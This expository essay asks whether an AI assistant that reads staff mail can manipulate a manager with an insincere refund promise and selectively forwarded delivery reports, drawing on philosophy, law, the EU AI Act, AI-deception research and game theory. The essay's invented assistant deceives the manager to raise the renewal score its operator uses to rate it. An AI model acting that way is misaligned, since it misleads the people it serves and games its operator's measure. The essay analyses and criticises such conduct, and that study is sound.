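# Whether an AI that observes people can steer their choices with pretended agreements and selective information

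## The question and its three parts: observation, a pretended agreement, chosen facts

Many companies now give AI systems access to their staff's mail, calendars and documents, and let those systems write to the staff. Such a system can learn a lot about the people it writes to, and their decisions may affect how well it does its task. It can try to persuade them with good reasons. It can also offer a deal it will not keep, or pass on only the facts that favour one choice. Philosophers, contract lawyers, game theorists and AI researchers have each studied some part of the question of whether such methods work, when they amount to manipulation and how to detect them. Few studies combine all the parts.

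In an invented case, an AI office assistant reads a team's mail and calendars, and its operator scores it on contract renewals. The assistant tells a manager in a message that if she renews a supplier's contract today, it will secure a refund for her next month. It does not plan to do so. Its working notes list the offer as a way to get the renewal and contain no step for claiming any money. The assistant also shows her three good delivery reports on the supplier and withholds two that record late deliveries.

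The assistant runs on a language model, which by itself only produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to other software in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a search of the mailbox, then the software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model continues from there. Memory works in much the same way, through notes that the software saves and includes in the model's input in later sessions. This loop does not guarantee that a promise made in one session will appear as a task months later.

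### What each part contributes

By observing the manager, the assistant can learn whom to approach, when, and with what. Suppose her mail shows that she is short of budget this quarter, and the calendar shows that the colleague who complained about late deliveries is on leave. A refund is then the right thing to tempt her with, and today is the right day to offer it. The assistant can also see which reports she has already opened, and withholding a report she has read would achieve nothing. But observation alone doesn't give her any false beliefs, and a good human assistant would use the same knowledge to remind her of the renewal deadline.

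A pretended agreement is an offer, promise or deal that a party presents as sincere but does not plan to keep. It changes what the manager expects the assistant to do. Klass and Ayres (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, argue that a stated intention matters only because it indicates how likely performance is, and that courts should normally read it as a claim that the chance is at least fifty per cent. The manager had no reason to expect a refund before the message, but now she thinks one is likely, so the contract looks cheaper even though nothing about the supplier has changed.

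Selective disclosure means choosing which true facts to show someone to steer their decision. It changes what the manager believes about the world. Across all five reports, two in five deliveries went badly. The three reports she sees are accurate, but none of the deliveries in them went badly.

She could be wrong about only one of these things. If she had all five reports but received the same false offer, she would judge the supplier correctly and the deal wrongly. She could check the supplier's record before deciding by asking a colleague for the delivery file. But no file can yet show whether next month's refund will be paid, so unless she can read the assistant's notes, she has to rely on its word.

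### Lies, omissions and true statements that mislead

Philosophers have not agreed on one definition of lying. The traditional one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a Sartre story, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking the man is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A lie also does not have to be believed, whereas on the traditional view a person deceives someone only if a false belief results. Researchers studying AI need a word for the attempt as well, so deception here means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief in someone in order to bring about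 some outcome.

The assistant left out two reports. On the traditional definition this was not a lie, because lying requires making a statement, though people can deceive by omission. If the assistant had instead written that all five deliveries arrived on time, it would have met the conditions for a lie, at least if we grant that it has beliefs and intentions.

American securities law also distinguishes pure omissions from half-truths, and the distinction fits this case. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's failure to disclose required information cannot support a private suit under one anti-fraud rule unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. In Justice Sotomayor's example, reported by SCOTUSblog, a child who says nothing about having eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission, while a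 child who tells his parents he had dessert tells a half-truth. Sending three good reports to support a renewal is likewise a half-truth.

Whether the assistant's silence is a pure omission depends on its job. In Sotomayor's sense, a pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. If the team relies on the assistant to flag late deliveries, the absence of a flag means there was nothing to flag. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people have agreed beforehand that silence stands for an answer, staying silent is equivalent to making a statement, and a person can lie by doing so.

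Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement that the speaker chooses or frames to produce a false belief. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Similarly, a manager who asks about trouble with deliveries might be told that the March, April and June shipments came on time, when the May and July shipments were late. Some philosophers count palters as lies, though the traditional definition of lying excludes them. Selective disclosure is a wider category that also includes openly one-sided statements, such as a barrister's closing speech. Whether such statements are manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, which is disputed.

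### Broken promises and insincere ones

Ayres and Klass (2004) point out in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* that children who say a parent lied by breaking a promise are usually confusing two wrongs, lying and breaking a promise. Breaking a promise violates an obligation but doesn't misrepresent an existing fact. However, a promise normally also conveys that the speaker now intends to perform it, and that can be false when the promise is made. Lord Bowen, an English judge, held in 1885 that a person's intention is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion."

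Marsili (2016) argues in *Lying by promising* that a promise to do something both expresses an intention to do it and entails an assertion that one will. A promise is therefore insincere if, when making it, the speaker intends not to perform, believes that he will not, or both. A borderline case is a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and intends to do his best, but thinks the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. Marsili counts this promise as insincere, though less severely so than if the mechanic also intended not to do the repair. J. L. Austin had denied in an early lecture that an insincere promise is a lie, calling it misleading and wrong instead, but the distinction matters little in the manager's case.

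A promise can be sincere and still go unfulfilled. Suppose the assistant meant what it wrote. It might have saved a reminder and filed the refund claim on the first of the month, only for the supplier to refuse. Its operator might have withdrawn its access to the purchasing system, or an update might have erased its notes. In each case the manager gets no money, but the assistant pretended nothing. Courts take the same view of people. Ayres and Klass call it well known that breach alone does not establish promissory fraud, because someone who meant to perform may have changed her mind. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI, similarly cautions that when an AI performs inconsistently because of limited capability or unfamiliar conditions, this is not necessarily deception.

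An insincere promise can also be kept. In the Greek myth, Atlas promises to take the sky back from Hercules after a short while, with no intention of doing so, and Hercules tricks him into keeping his word. Ayres and Klass add a commercial case. Leona signs a contract under which she will either buy Donald's land for $100,000 within a year or pay him $5,000. She has already decided not to buy and only wants to keep the plot from a competitor. Donald thinks there is a fair chance of a sale, so he charges her less than he would for simply holding the land off the market. She pays the $5,000 as agreed, but she has still misled him. Anyone who looked for pretended agreements by counting broken promises would miss Leona's and wrongly blame the assistant whose refund claim the supplier refused.

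The same article distinguishes not intending to perform from intending not to perform, a difference that courts almost always overlook and that matters more for language models than for most people. A model might write "I will secure a refund" simply because helpful messages tend to read that way, with nothing in its notes for or against getting one. The model has no plan to get the refund, so the manager's estimate of her chances is as wrong as if the model had planned not to get it. Under Marsili's formal condition, such a promise is not insincere unless the model also represents the refund as unlikely. It still fits the definition of a pretended agreement, which requires only that the party present the offer as sincere and have no plan to keep it. Klass and Ayres urge courts to recognise negligent misrepresentation of intent, which may be the closest legal description of this failure.

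### A taxonomy for AI systems

These definitions all depend on belief and intention, and it is unclear whether a language model has either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining deception as outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients. It classifies cases by mechanism, by object (what the false belief is about) and by how goal-directed the process behind the output was.

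There are three mechanisms. Fabrication actively produces false content. Omission fails to provide relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion uses technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what a listener would naturally infer. The objects number seven: the outside world, the model's own certainty, its reasoning, its sources, its capabilities, its future commitments and its objectives. Future commitments cover promises and stated intentions that the model does not intend to honour, which is where the refund belongs. Applied to the office, the two relevant rows of their grid look like this:

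| | Fabrication | Omission | Pragmatic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the world | "All five deliveries came on time" | No mention of the two late deliveries | "March, April and June came on time," when May and July were late |
| Future commitments | "I will secure you a refund," with no plan to do so | Discussing a refund without disclosing a plan to drop the matter once she signs | "I will ask for a refund," when the contract rules refunds out |

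The columns overlap. Sending only three of five reports is omission because two are missing, and also distortion because of the impression the three create. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) uses the same mechanisms in its instructions to models, and classifies false promises as fabrication, concealed conflicting intentions as omission, and selective emphasis as distortion. The office assistant uses at least two of these mechanisms in a single message.

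Goal-directedness is harder to establish because the same statement can have different causes. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible claim. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. They call only the last case strategic deception, and ask for functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient advances it, and selects the output on that basis. These criteria don't require a view on machine consciousness.

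Under their rules, a false future commitment can only be strategic, so a refund promise that a model writes out of habit doesn't fit in the row where most readers would look for it. It probably belongs under capabilities, as an overstatement of what the assistant can arrange. The office assistant as described belongs in the row because its notes link the offer to the renewal.

### Capability, behaviour and effect

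There are three separate claims here: that the assistant can deceive the manager, that it does so when nobody asks it to, and that the deception changes her decision. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A researcher can test whether the AI is capable of this by instructing it to use a false refund offer to win the renewal, then checking whether the message is coherent and suited to its target. One clear success is enough to show the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence because a better instruction might have worked.

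To find out whether it does, the researcher removes the instruction, keeps the renewal score, runs many conversations, and counts the offers that the assistant never acts on. Shi and colleagues recommend varying whether deception serves the model's apparent interests, and they list comparing stated intentions with later actions as one available method. In the office, that means running the assistant with and without the renewal score. If the false offers disappear when the score is removed, a goal is the more likely explanation, whereas a habit from training is more likely if they stay as frequent.

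*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes propensity from efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques under given conditions. Efficacy is how much the interaction changes people's beliefs or actions, measured against a baseline. The paper calls this persuasive efficacy because a person who changes her mind may have responded to a fair argument in the same conversation. Benchmarks, the standard tests that score a model's output, can measure propensity but not efficacy, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her view, and a simulated user is only as informative as the simulation is realistic.

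Measuring the effect on the manager therefore requires testing managers and including a comparison group, because she might have renewed the supplier anyway. Isolating the contribution of each part would take eight groups, one for each combination of whether the manager gets the refund offer, whether she sees three reports or all five, and whether the assistant has read the mail. Varying the size of the refund or the number of bad reports would take more groups.

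A measured effect on the manager's choice does not show that she is worse off. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm by subverting a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. It causes outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or actions in a way that goes against their interests. If the supplier is still the best available despite two late deliveries, the manager who renews has suffered process harm but may have lost nothing else, although the refund she expected was never going to come.

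## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The claim that the assistant subverted the manager's reasoning depends on a distinction between subverting someone's reasoning and appealing to it, and scholars disagree about where to draw that line. Krook (2025) writes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the definition of manipulation is contested and varies between fields. In medicine, the word may refer to tricking a patient into a procedure, and in law to inducing someone to trade a stock at an artificially inflated price.

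Persuasion and coercion are clearer concepts than manipulation. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate them with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff can still refuse. Putting a gun to their heads would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option. A real refund would resemble the overtime pay. If an assistant openly offers another manager a real discount, it gives her a reason to renew, so an incentive alone doesn't make its message manipulative.

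### Competing definitions and their counterexamples

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. They imagine a man who loves martinis but should not drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of him. He knows what they are doing and can weigh it, so they are not manipulating him. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, and they quietly post true articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He stays sober, as he agrees he should, but these friends have manipulated him. On this account, manipulation requires neither a falsehood nor a bad outcome.

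The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is too hard to define what makes an influence hidden. He asks, for example, whether a government must explain the psychology behind graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only a roughly correct idea of why the warnings are there, and that most people understand that health officials want to inform and frighten them. The same warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce them so that smokers would drink instead.

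Open guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Nothing about this is hidden, and she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues answer that either the daughter cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or she can resist and gives in, which means she acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it also excludes nagging and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulation. Klenk rejects the hiddenness requirement but sees its appeal. If someone knows about an influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be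 hidden distinguishes it from both cases.

Other definitions concern how the influence affects reasoning. Under the strictest, manipulation bypasses deliberation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with the popular image of subliminal advertising. Hardly any everyday tactic fits this definition, since even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about it. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is far too broad, because it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and a smart suit at a job interview. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as influence that damages reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason so that that person responds badly to the reasons they have. This covers both the guilt trip and the clever lie, but it leaves open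 which reasons count.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago makes Othello fail on all of these. The account has difficulty with pressure that involves no trickery. A teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in need not have caused any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle answered in 2025 that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he wrote, leaves open whether this will convince anyone. Supporters of such accounts also disagree about whose standard applies. Noggle's 1996 version says the manipulator induces a state that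 he himself regards as faulty, while others require that it actually be faulty.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. His example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which optimises for a goal without regard to whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. The definition easily covers open guilt trips but has more trouble with a case from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks these arguments will win her the election. The voters receive good reasons and can check them, so it is hard to see how she has manipulated them. Klenk accepts that she is still manipulative, since she cares only about what works. He also concedes that it remains a challenge to keep the definition from counting too much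 generative AI as manipulative.

Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen each argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case of manipulation. Barnhill argues that for many purposes, agreeing on what "manipulation" means matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. This is good advice for research on AI, because an experimenter can count false offers and missing reports without first deciding between Noggle's and Klenk's definitions.

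### The refund promise

On almost all of these accounts, the false refund offer is manipulative. Susser and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which the dealership manager threatens to fire staff who refuse to work late but has no authority to fire them. The staff know that she is influencing them, but they are wrong about how, because they misunderstand their options. The office manager is in the same position. On Noggle's account the offer gives her a false belief, and on Renzo's it uses her sensible reasoning about price against her. Klenk's definition also fits, since the assistant's notes list the offer only as a way to get the renewal. Only the strictest version of the bypassing account excludes the offer, because the office manager may think carefully about the price before she signs. This counts against the account, since false promises are among the techniques that philosophers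 most readily call manipulative.

The accounts disagree when the refund offer is genuine. Suppose the assistant did plan to claim the money and chose the offer only because it would work. For Susser and colleagues this would be persuasion, like the overtime pay. Klenk's definition seems to make it manipulative, as with the politician, even though the manager gets exactly what she expected. Anyone studying pretended agreements has a reason to prefer Susser and colleagues' narrower account, because Klenk's puts honest and dishonest offers in the same category.

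Susser and colleagues add that manipulation is a "success concept", so the assistant has manipulated the manager only if its attempt affects her decision. They call the attempt itself a "manipulative practice", meaning a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. If she had decided to renew before she opened the message, the assistant used a manipulative practice on her but did not manipulate her. Google DeepMind's researchers make a similar distinction between propensity and efficacy in their experiments.

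Much of the writing on insincere promises is older than the debate about manipulation. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. Kant argues first that if everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the method would stop working. He also argues that the lender cannot agree to being treated this way, because the scheme depends on the lender not knowing about it.

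Both arguments apply to the office case. Managers who learned that assistants routinely invent refunds would ignore all refund offers, including honest ones. This manager also could not knowingly accept the offer, because the assistant has no plan to get the refund, so there is nothing to accept. Renzo develops the Kantian idea further, arguing that a manipulator uses the victim's own capacity to act on reasons as a means to the manipulator's ends, even when the manipulation benefits the victim. On his view, an invented refund offer would still be an imposition even if it steered the manager to the best supplier.

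John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) sets out the conditions for making a promise. A sincere promise requires the speaker to intend to do the promised act, which Searle calls the sincerity condition. Because people also make promises without that intention, Searle weakened the condition to require only that the speaker take responsibility for having it. The assistant's message can therefore be a promise even if nobody can tell what the model intends, but someone must take that responsibility. A language model is a poor candidate, and the operator who connected it to the manager's inbox is a better one.

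In the United States, a person who sues for promissory fraud, the wrong that Ayres and Klass analyse, generally has to prove more than that the speaker did not intend to perform. She must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that the speaker meant her to rely on it, and that she justifiably relied on it and lost something as a result. Because it requires loss, the tort is narrower than the philosophical accounts. A manager who would have renewed anyway has no claim for damages, although the assistant misled her. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness is hard to apply, because the operator may never have seen the offer and courts have no settled method for deciding whether a language model meets it.

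### The withheld reports

The three good delivery reports are accurate and relevant, and the assistant sent them openly. The accounts disagree about this case, and the answer under each one depends on details that hardly mattered for the refund.

If manipulation is hidden influence, whether selective information manipulates the manager depends on what she assumes about it. She may take a message headed "delivery record" to be complete, but the heading "the case for renewing" gives her reason to look for the other side. The calorie articles already show that true information can be used to manipulate, and Susser and colleagues discuss a closer case from government. Minnesota told its residents that 90 per cent of them pay their taxes, in order to get the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the figure, because its purpose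 may have been hidden. They see no such problem with nutrition labels, since shoppers understand why the labels are there.

On Renzo's account, whether this is manipulation depends on which reasons count. The two late deliveries are reasons to hesitate whether or not the manager has heard of them, and the assistant has prevented her from responding to them. But she reasons well from the evidence she has, since every report she has seen is good. On Noggle's account, it matters what she ends up believing. If she concludes that the supplier is reliably on time, the assistant has induced a false belief, but she may have no false belief if she expects assistants to forward only good news.

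The assistant picks reports by their effect on the renewal, so under Klenk's definition the selection is manipulative whatever she believes. That definition may be too strict, because a barrister also picks evidence by its effect on the verdict. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. For the assistant, that would mean sending all five reports. For the barrister, it would mean summarizing both sides, so every closing speech would fail the test. A defender of Klenk could answer that a trial as a whole reveals reasons, because the opposing barrister supplies whatever this one omits. But nobody in the office has the job of arguing against the renewal, and the colleague who complained about late deliveries is on leave.

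Everyone who writes a message selects what to include, so selection alone cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even nutrition information might subtly steer people towards choosing food for health rather than taste. Some framing is also unavoidable, since a doctor who gives both a survival rate and a death rate has to put one first. Deliberate framing can still be wrong, although some defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve people's decisions) conclude that it is harmless because some framing is unavoidable. The encyclopedia compares the situation to a crowded subway train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. A job candidate who uses the crush to knock a rival out of the closing door still wrongs him. Likewise, an assistant that has to shorten its summary is not free to cut whatever would hurt the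 renewal.

The wrong may be a breach of a duty to inform. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Patricia Greenspan ties the wrong to the terms of the relationship between the two people. On either view, much depends on why the assistant is in the office. If the company installed it to keep managers informed about suppliers, the manager is entitled to the two bad reports. A sales agent working for the supplier would owe her much less. But a duty to inform does not explain the calorie articles, because those friends withheld nothing they owed the drinker, and Susser and colleagues still say they manipulated him.

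A claim to neutrality explains more of the office case. The encyclopedia suggests that exaggerating an option's advantages probably works best on someone who believes she is getting objective advice. Most customers are skeptical of a salesperson's pitch, but they are likely to be less skeptical of a message from the assistant that keeps their calendar. This is also why the heading matters so much, since a message headed "the case for renewing" is not presented as neutral. An honest heading is only a partial remedy, though, because knowing that the other reports exist helps the manager only a little if she cannot get them from anyone else.

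The assistant also has a covert goal, because the manager doesn't know that its operator scores it on renewals. The bribed cigarette warnings isolate this factor, because the warnings are accurate and only their purpose is hidden. But having a covert goal is too broad a test for manipulation in general. A colleague who sends all five reports while privately hoping for a renewal has not manipulated anyone. In the office case, the covert goal matters mainly because it keeps the assistant's claim to be neutral believable. If the manager had known about the score, she would probably have asked whether there were more reports.

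Susser and colleagues treat targeting as something that makes manipulation worse, not as part of its definition. They expect a strategy to be more effective the more closely it fits one person's weaknesses. An assistant that observes what this manager has already read and picks its three reports to suit is therefore more worrying than one that sends the same three to everyone.

### Whether an AI can manipulate without human-like intentions

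Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. They argue that people expect hidden influences, which are everywhere, but not deliberate meddling. This requirement may be too strict even for people. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, though she does not consciously mean to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form the intentions that some theories require.

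The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever produce more purchases. It may settle on a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. They could also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care. On that last view, an operator who scored the assistant on renewals and never looked at its messages would be at fault without having planned any manipulation.

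Klenk replaces intention with function. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, which explains the design even if no designer had that aim. The renewal score similarly explains why the office assistant's messages look as they do, provided the operator uses the score to train or adjust the system.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it.

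- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a diagram of causes and effects, a path then leads from the system's actions through the person's behaviour to its objective. In the office the path would run from the message through the manager's decision to the renewal score.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if, in performing it, the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
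- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** One definition that they discuss compares how well off the person is with how well off she would have been without the action.

This reading of intent is based on behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that they make no claim about machine minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. They also cite co-author Henry Ashton's basic conditions for intent. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant could have sent all five reports. If it can see the purchasing records, it can tell whether the contract was renewed. Its notes connect the offer to the renewal, and the renewal raises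 its score. Real systems rarely leave such notes, so some researchers propose causal tests of intent.

Each axis is difficult to use in a definition. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, since a system may never learn the rewarded behaviour during training, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance without an incentive. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would cover a single bad message that a system produced while trying out actions at random. Covertness is too broad, because few users understand how a language model works, and in that sense nearly everything it does is covert. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may also prompt them to say yes.

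Judging whether influence is harmful requires a baseline, and choosing one involves value judgements. People's views change without any AI, often for the better, so a change alone doesn't show harm. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software that sets the order of maths exercises exists to change what students believe about mathematics, and students may be glad that it does. Of the four axes, they consider covertness the most likely to be necessary for manipulation. This view is close to that of Susser and colleagues, and it has the same difficulty with guilt trips, which can seem manipulative even when they are open.

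A critic could object that calling a model "manipulative" stretches the word, because people use it to criticise someone's conduct, and a chess program can also be understood as planning towards an objective. The objection is fair when the question is blame. It matters less to the manager, whose belief about the refund is false whether or not the model has intentions in the human sense. A behavioural definition at least gives researchers something to look for while the debate about machine minds continues.

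The objection is stronger against Klenk's account than against the behavioural reading of intent. It is unclear whether the aim of revealing reasons explains any sentence a language model produces, so on his account even its honest answers might count as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues require a systematic pattern that serves an objective, which excludes most honest answers but also excludes a refund offer that the model writes only out of habit. Klenk's account would count that offer as manipulative, and the manager would probably want it to.

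*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates process harm from outcome harm. Opt-out organ donation shows why the distinction is useful. Making donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people rarely bother to change a default. The outcome may be good, but someone can still object that the policy works around people's judgement. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats the damage to autonomy as deeper than any economic loss, whereas European lawmakers made the outcome the deciding factor.

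### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the uses of AI that the European Union bans, and its original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

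The words "or the effect" mean that the distortion need not be intended. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without being designed to use them. Under the guidelines, deceptive techniques also include misleading as well as false information. Both the refund offer and the selection of reports could therefore qualify as techniques under Article 5, and on this point the law is at least as broad as most of the philosophical accounts.

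The harm requirement makes the ban much narrower. A missing refund on one office contract is unlikely to be significant harm, even if the manager would never have renewed without the offer. She would then have been manipulated on nearly every account above, but the assistant's operator would not have breached Article 5. If an AI used the same methods to get a pensioner to sign away his house, the harm would be much more likely to be significant. An AI that covertly posted the calorie articles and kept someone sober would also fall outside the ban, because Article 5 does not prohibit process harm on its own.

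Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where they distort behaviour and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 also listed known or predicted personality traits. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) wanted lawmakers to go further and protect psychological traits in general, such as how suggestible someone is, because AI systems can infer these from online data. The final text left personality traits out. A manager's tight budget this quarter probably doesn't count as a "specific economic situation" under the article either, although it is the kind of weakness that the assistant looked for in her mail.

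Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected behaviour but ignored preferences. A system might change what someone wants today and affect her behaviour only much later, when nobody connects the two. The adopted article still refers to behaviour. Krook worries similarly about chatbots that people use for emotional support, where each conversation may seem insignificant while the user's mental health deteriorates over months. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. He doubts that telling users they are talking to a machine would help much, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen their trust in it.

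## When a pretended agreement or one-sided disclosure should work: game theory and its tests on people

These definitions leave open whether the assistant's methods would work on a manager who thinks carefully. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, is a demanding test because it usually assumes that everyone is rational and knows what the others want. Under those assumptions, the assistant loses most of its advantage. The assistant regains much of that advantage if the manager doesn't know its goal or how many reports exist. Experiments also suggest that many people are not suspicious enough even when they have the facts they need.

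### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The refund offer is cheap talk, since the manager can neither enforce it nor check it before she signs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls it a confusion to conclude, as some economists do, that rational people ignore all such messages. Talk affects payoffs whenever listeners respond to it, and a speaker who shares the listener's interests would lose by misleading them.

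In their main example, a company called Rayco must give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the case between these extremes, where the sender wants to exaggerate only a little. They showed that the sender in effect reports only a range containing the truth. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she would like Rayco to rate her 0.05 above the truth. Rayco can't take exact figures literally, because she would add 0.05. It can believe her if she says only whether she is below 0.13, between 0.13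 and 0.47, or above 0.47. If her ability were 0.3, claiming the top range would get her a rating of about 0.73, far higher than she wants. The more she wants to exaggerate, the fewer ranges are credible, and from 0.25 upwards nothing she says is credible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist but confirmed the theorem.

The assistant's operator scores it on renewals, not on whether the supplier is any good, so it is like a Sally who wants the demanding job whatever her ability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives this as a standard case in which no equilibrium is informative. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.) A rational manager who knew about the score would therefore learn nothing from the assistant's praise for the supplier.

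Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. If someone wants to eat with a friend and says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement passes both tests. The refund offer fails both, because the assistant wants the manager to believe it whether or not it is true, and has nothing more to gain from claiming the money once she has signed.

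A promise can also be self-committing without being self-signalling. In an example that Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which raises Artemis's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concludes that Calliope should ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help the two hunters a good deal.

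The refund offer could still move a rational manager for at least two reasons. She may not know that the assistant has a score to protect, in which case she will treat it like the Sally who has no reason to lie. She may also know that assistants differ. Suppose that 70 per cent of them keep their promises and the rest make identical promises they don't plan to keep. She should then believe any such promise with a probability of 0.7. A pretended agreement is therefore as credible as the honest ones around it, and it becomes less credible as pretended agreements become more common. Kant made a similar point about insincere promises.

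### The acceptance rule

How confident the manager must be that the assistant will keep its promise depends on what she could gain and lose. Let g be her gain if the assistant keeps the promise, and l her loss if it does not, both compared with refusing the offer. If she thinks the chance that it will keep the promise is p, accepting is worth p × g − (1 − p) × l on average. This is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l).

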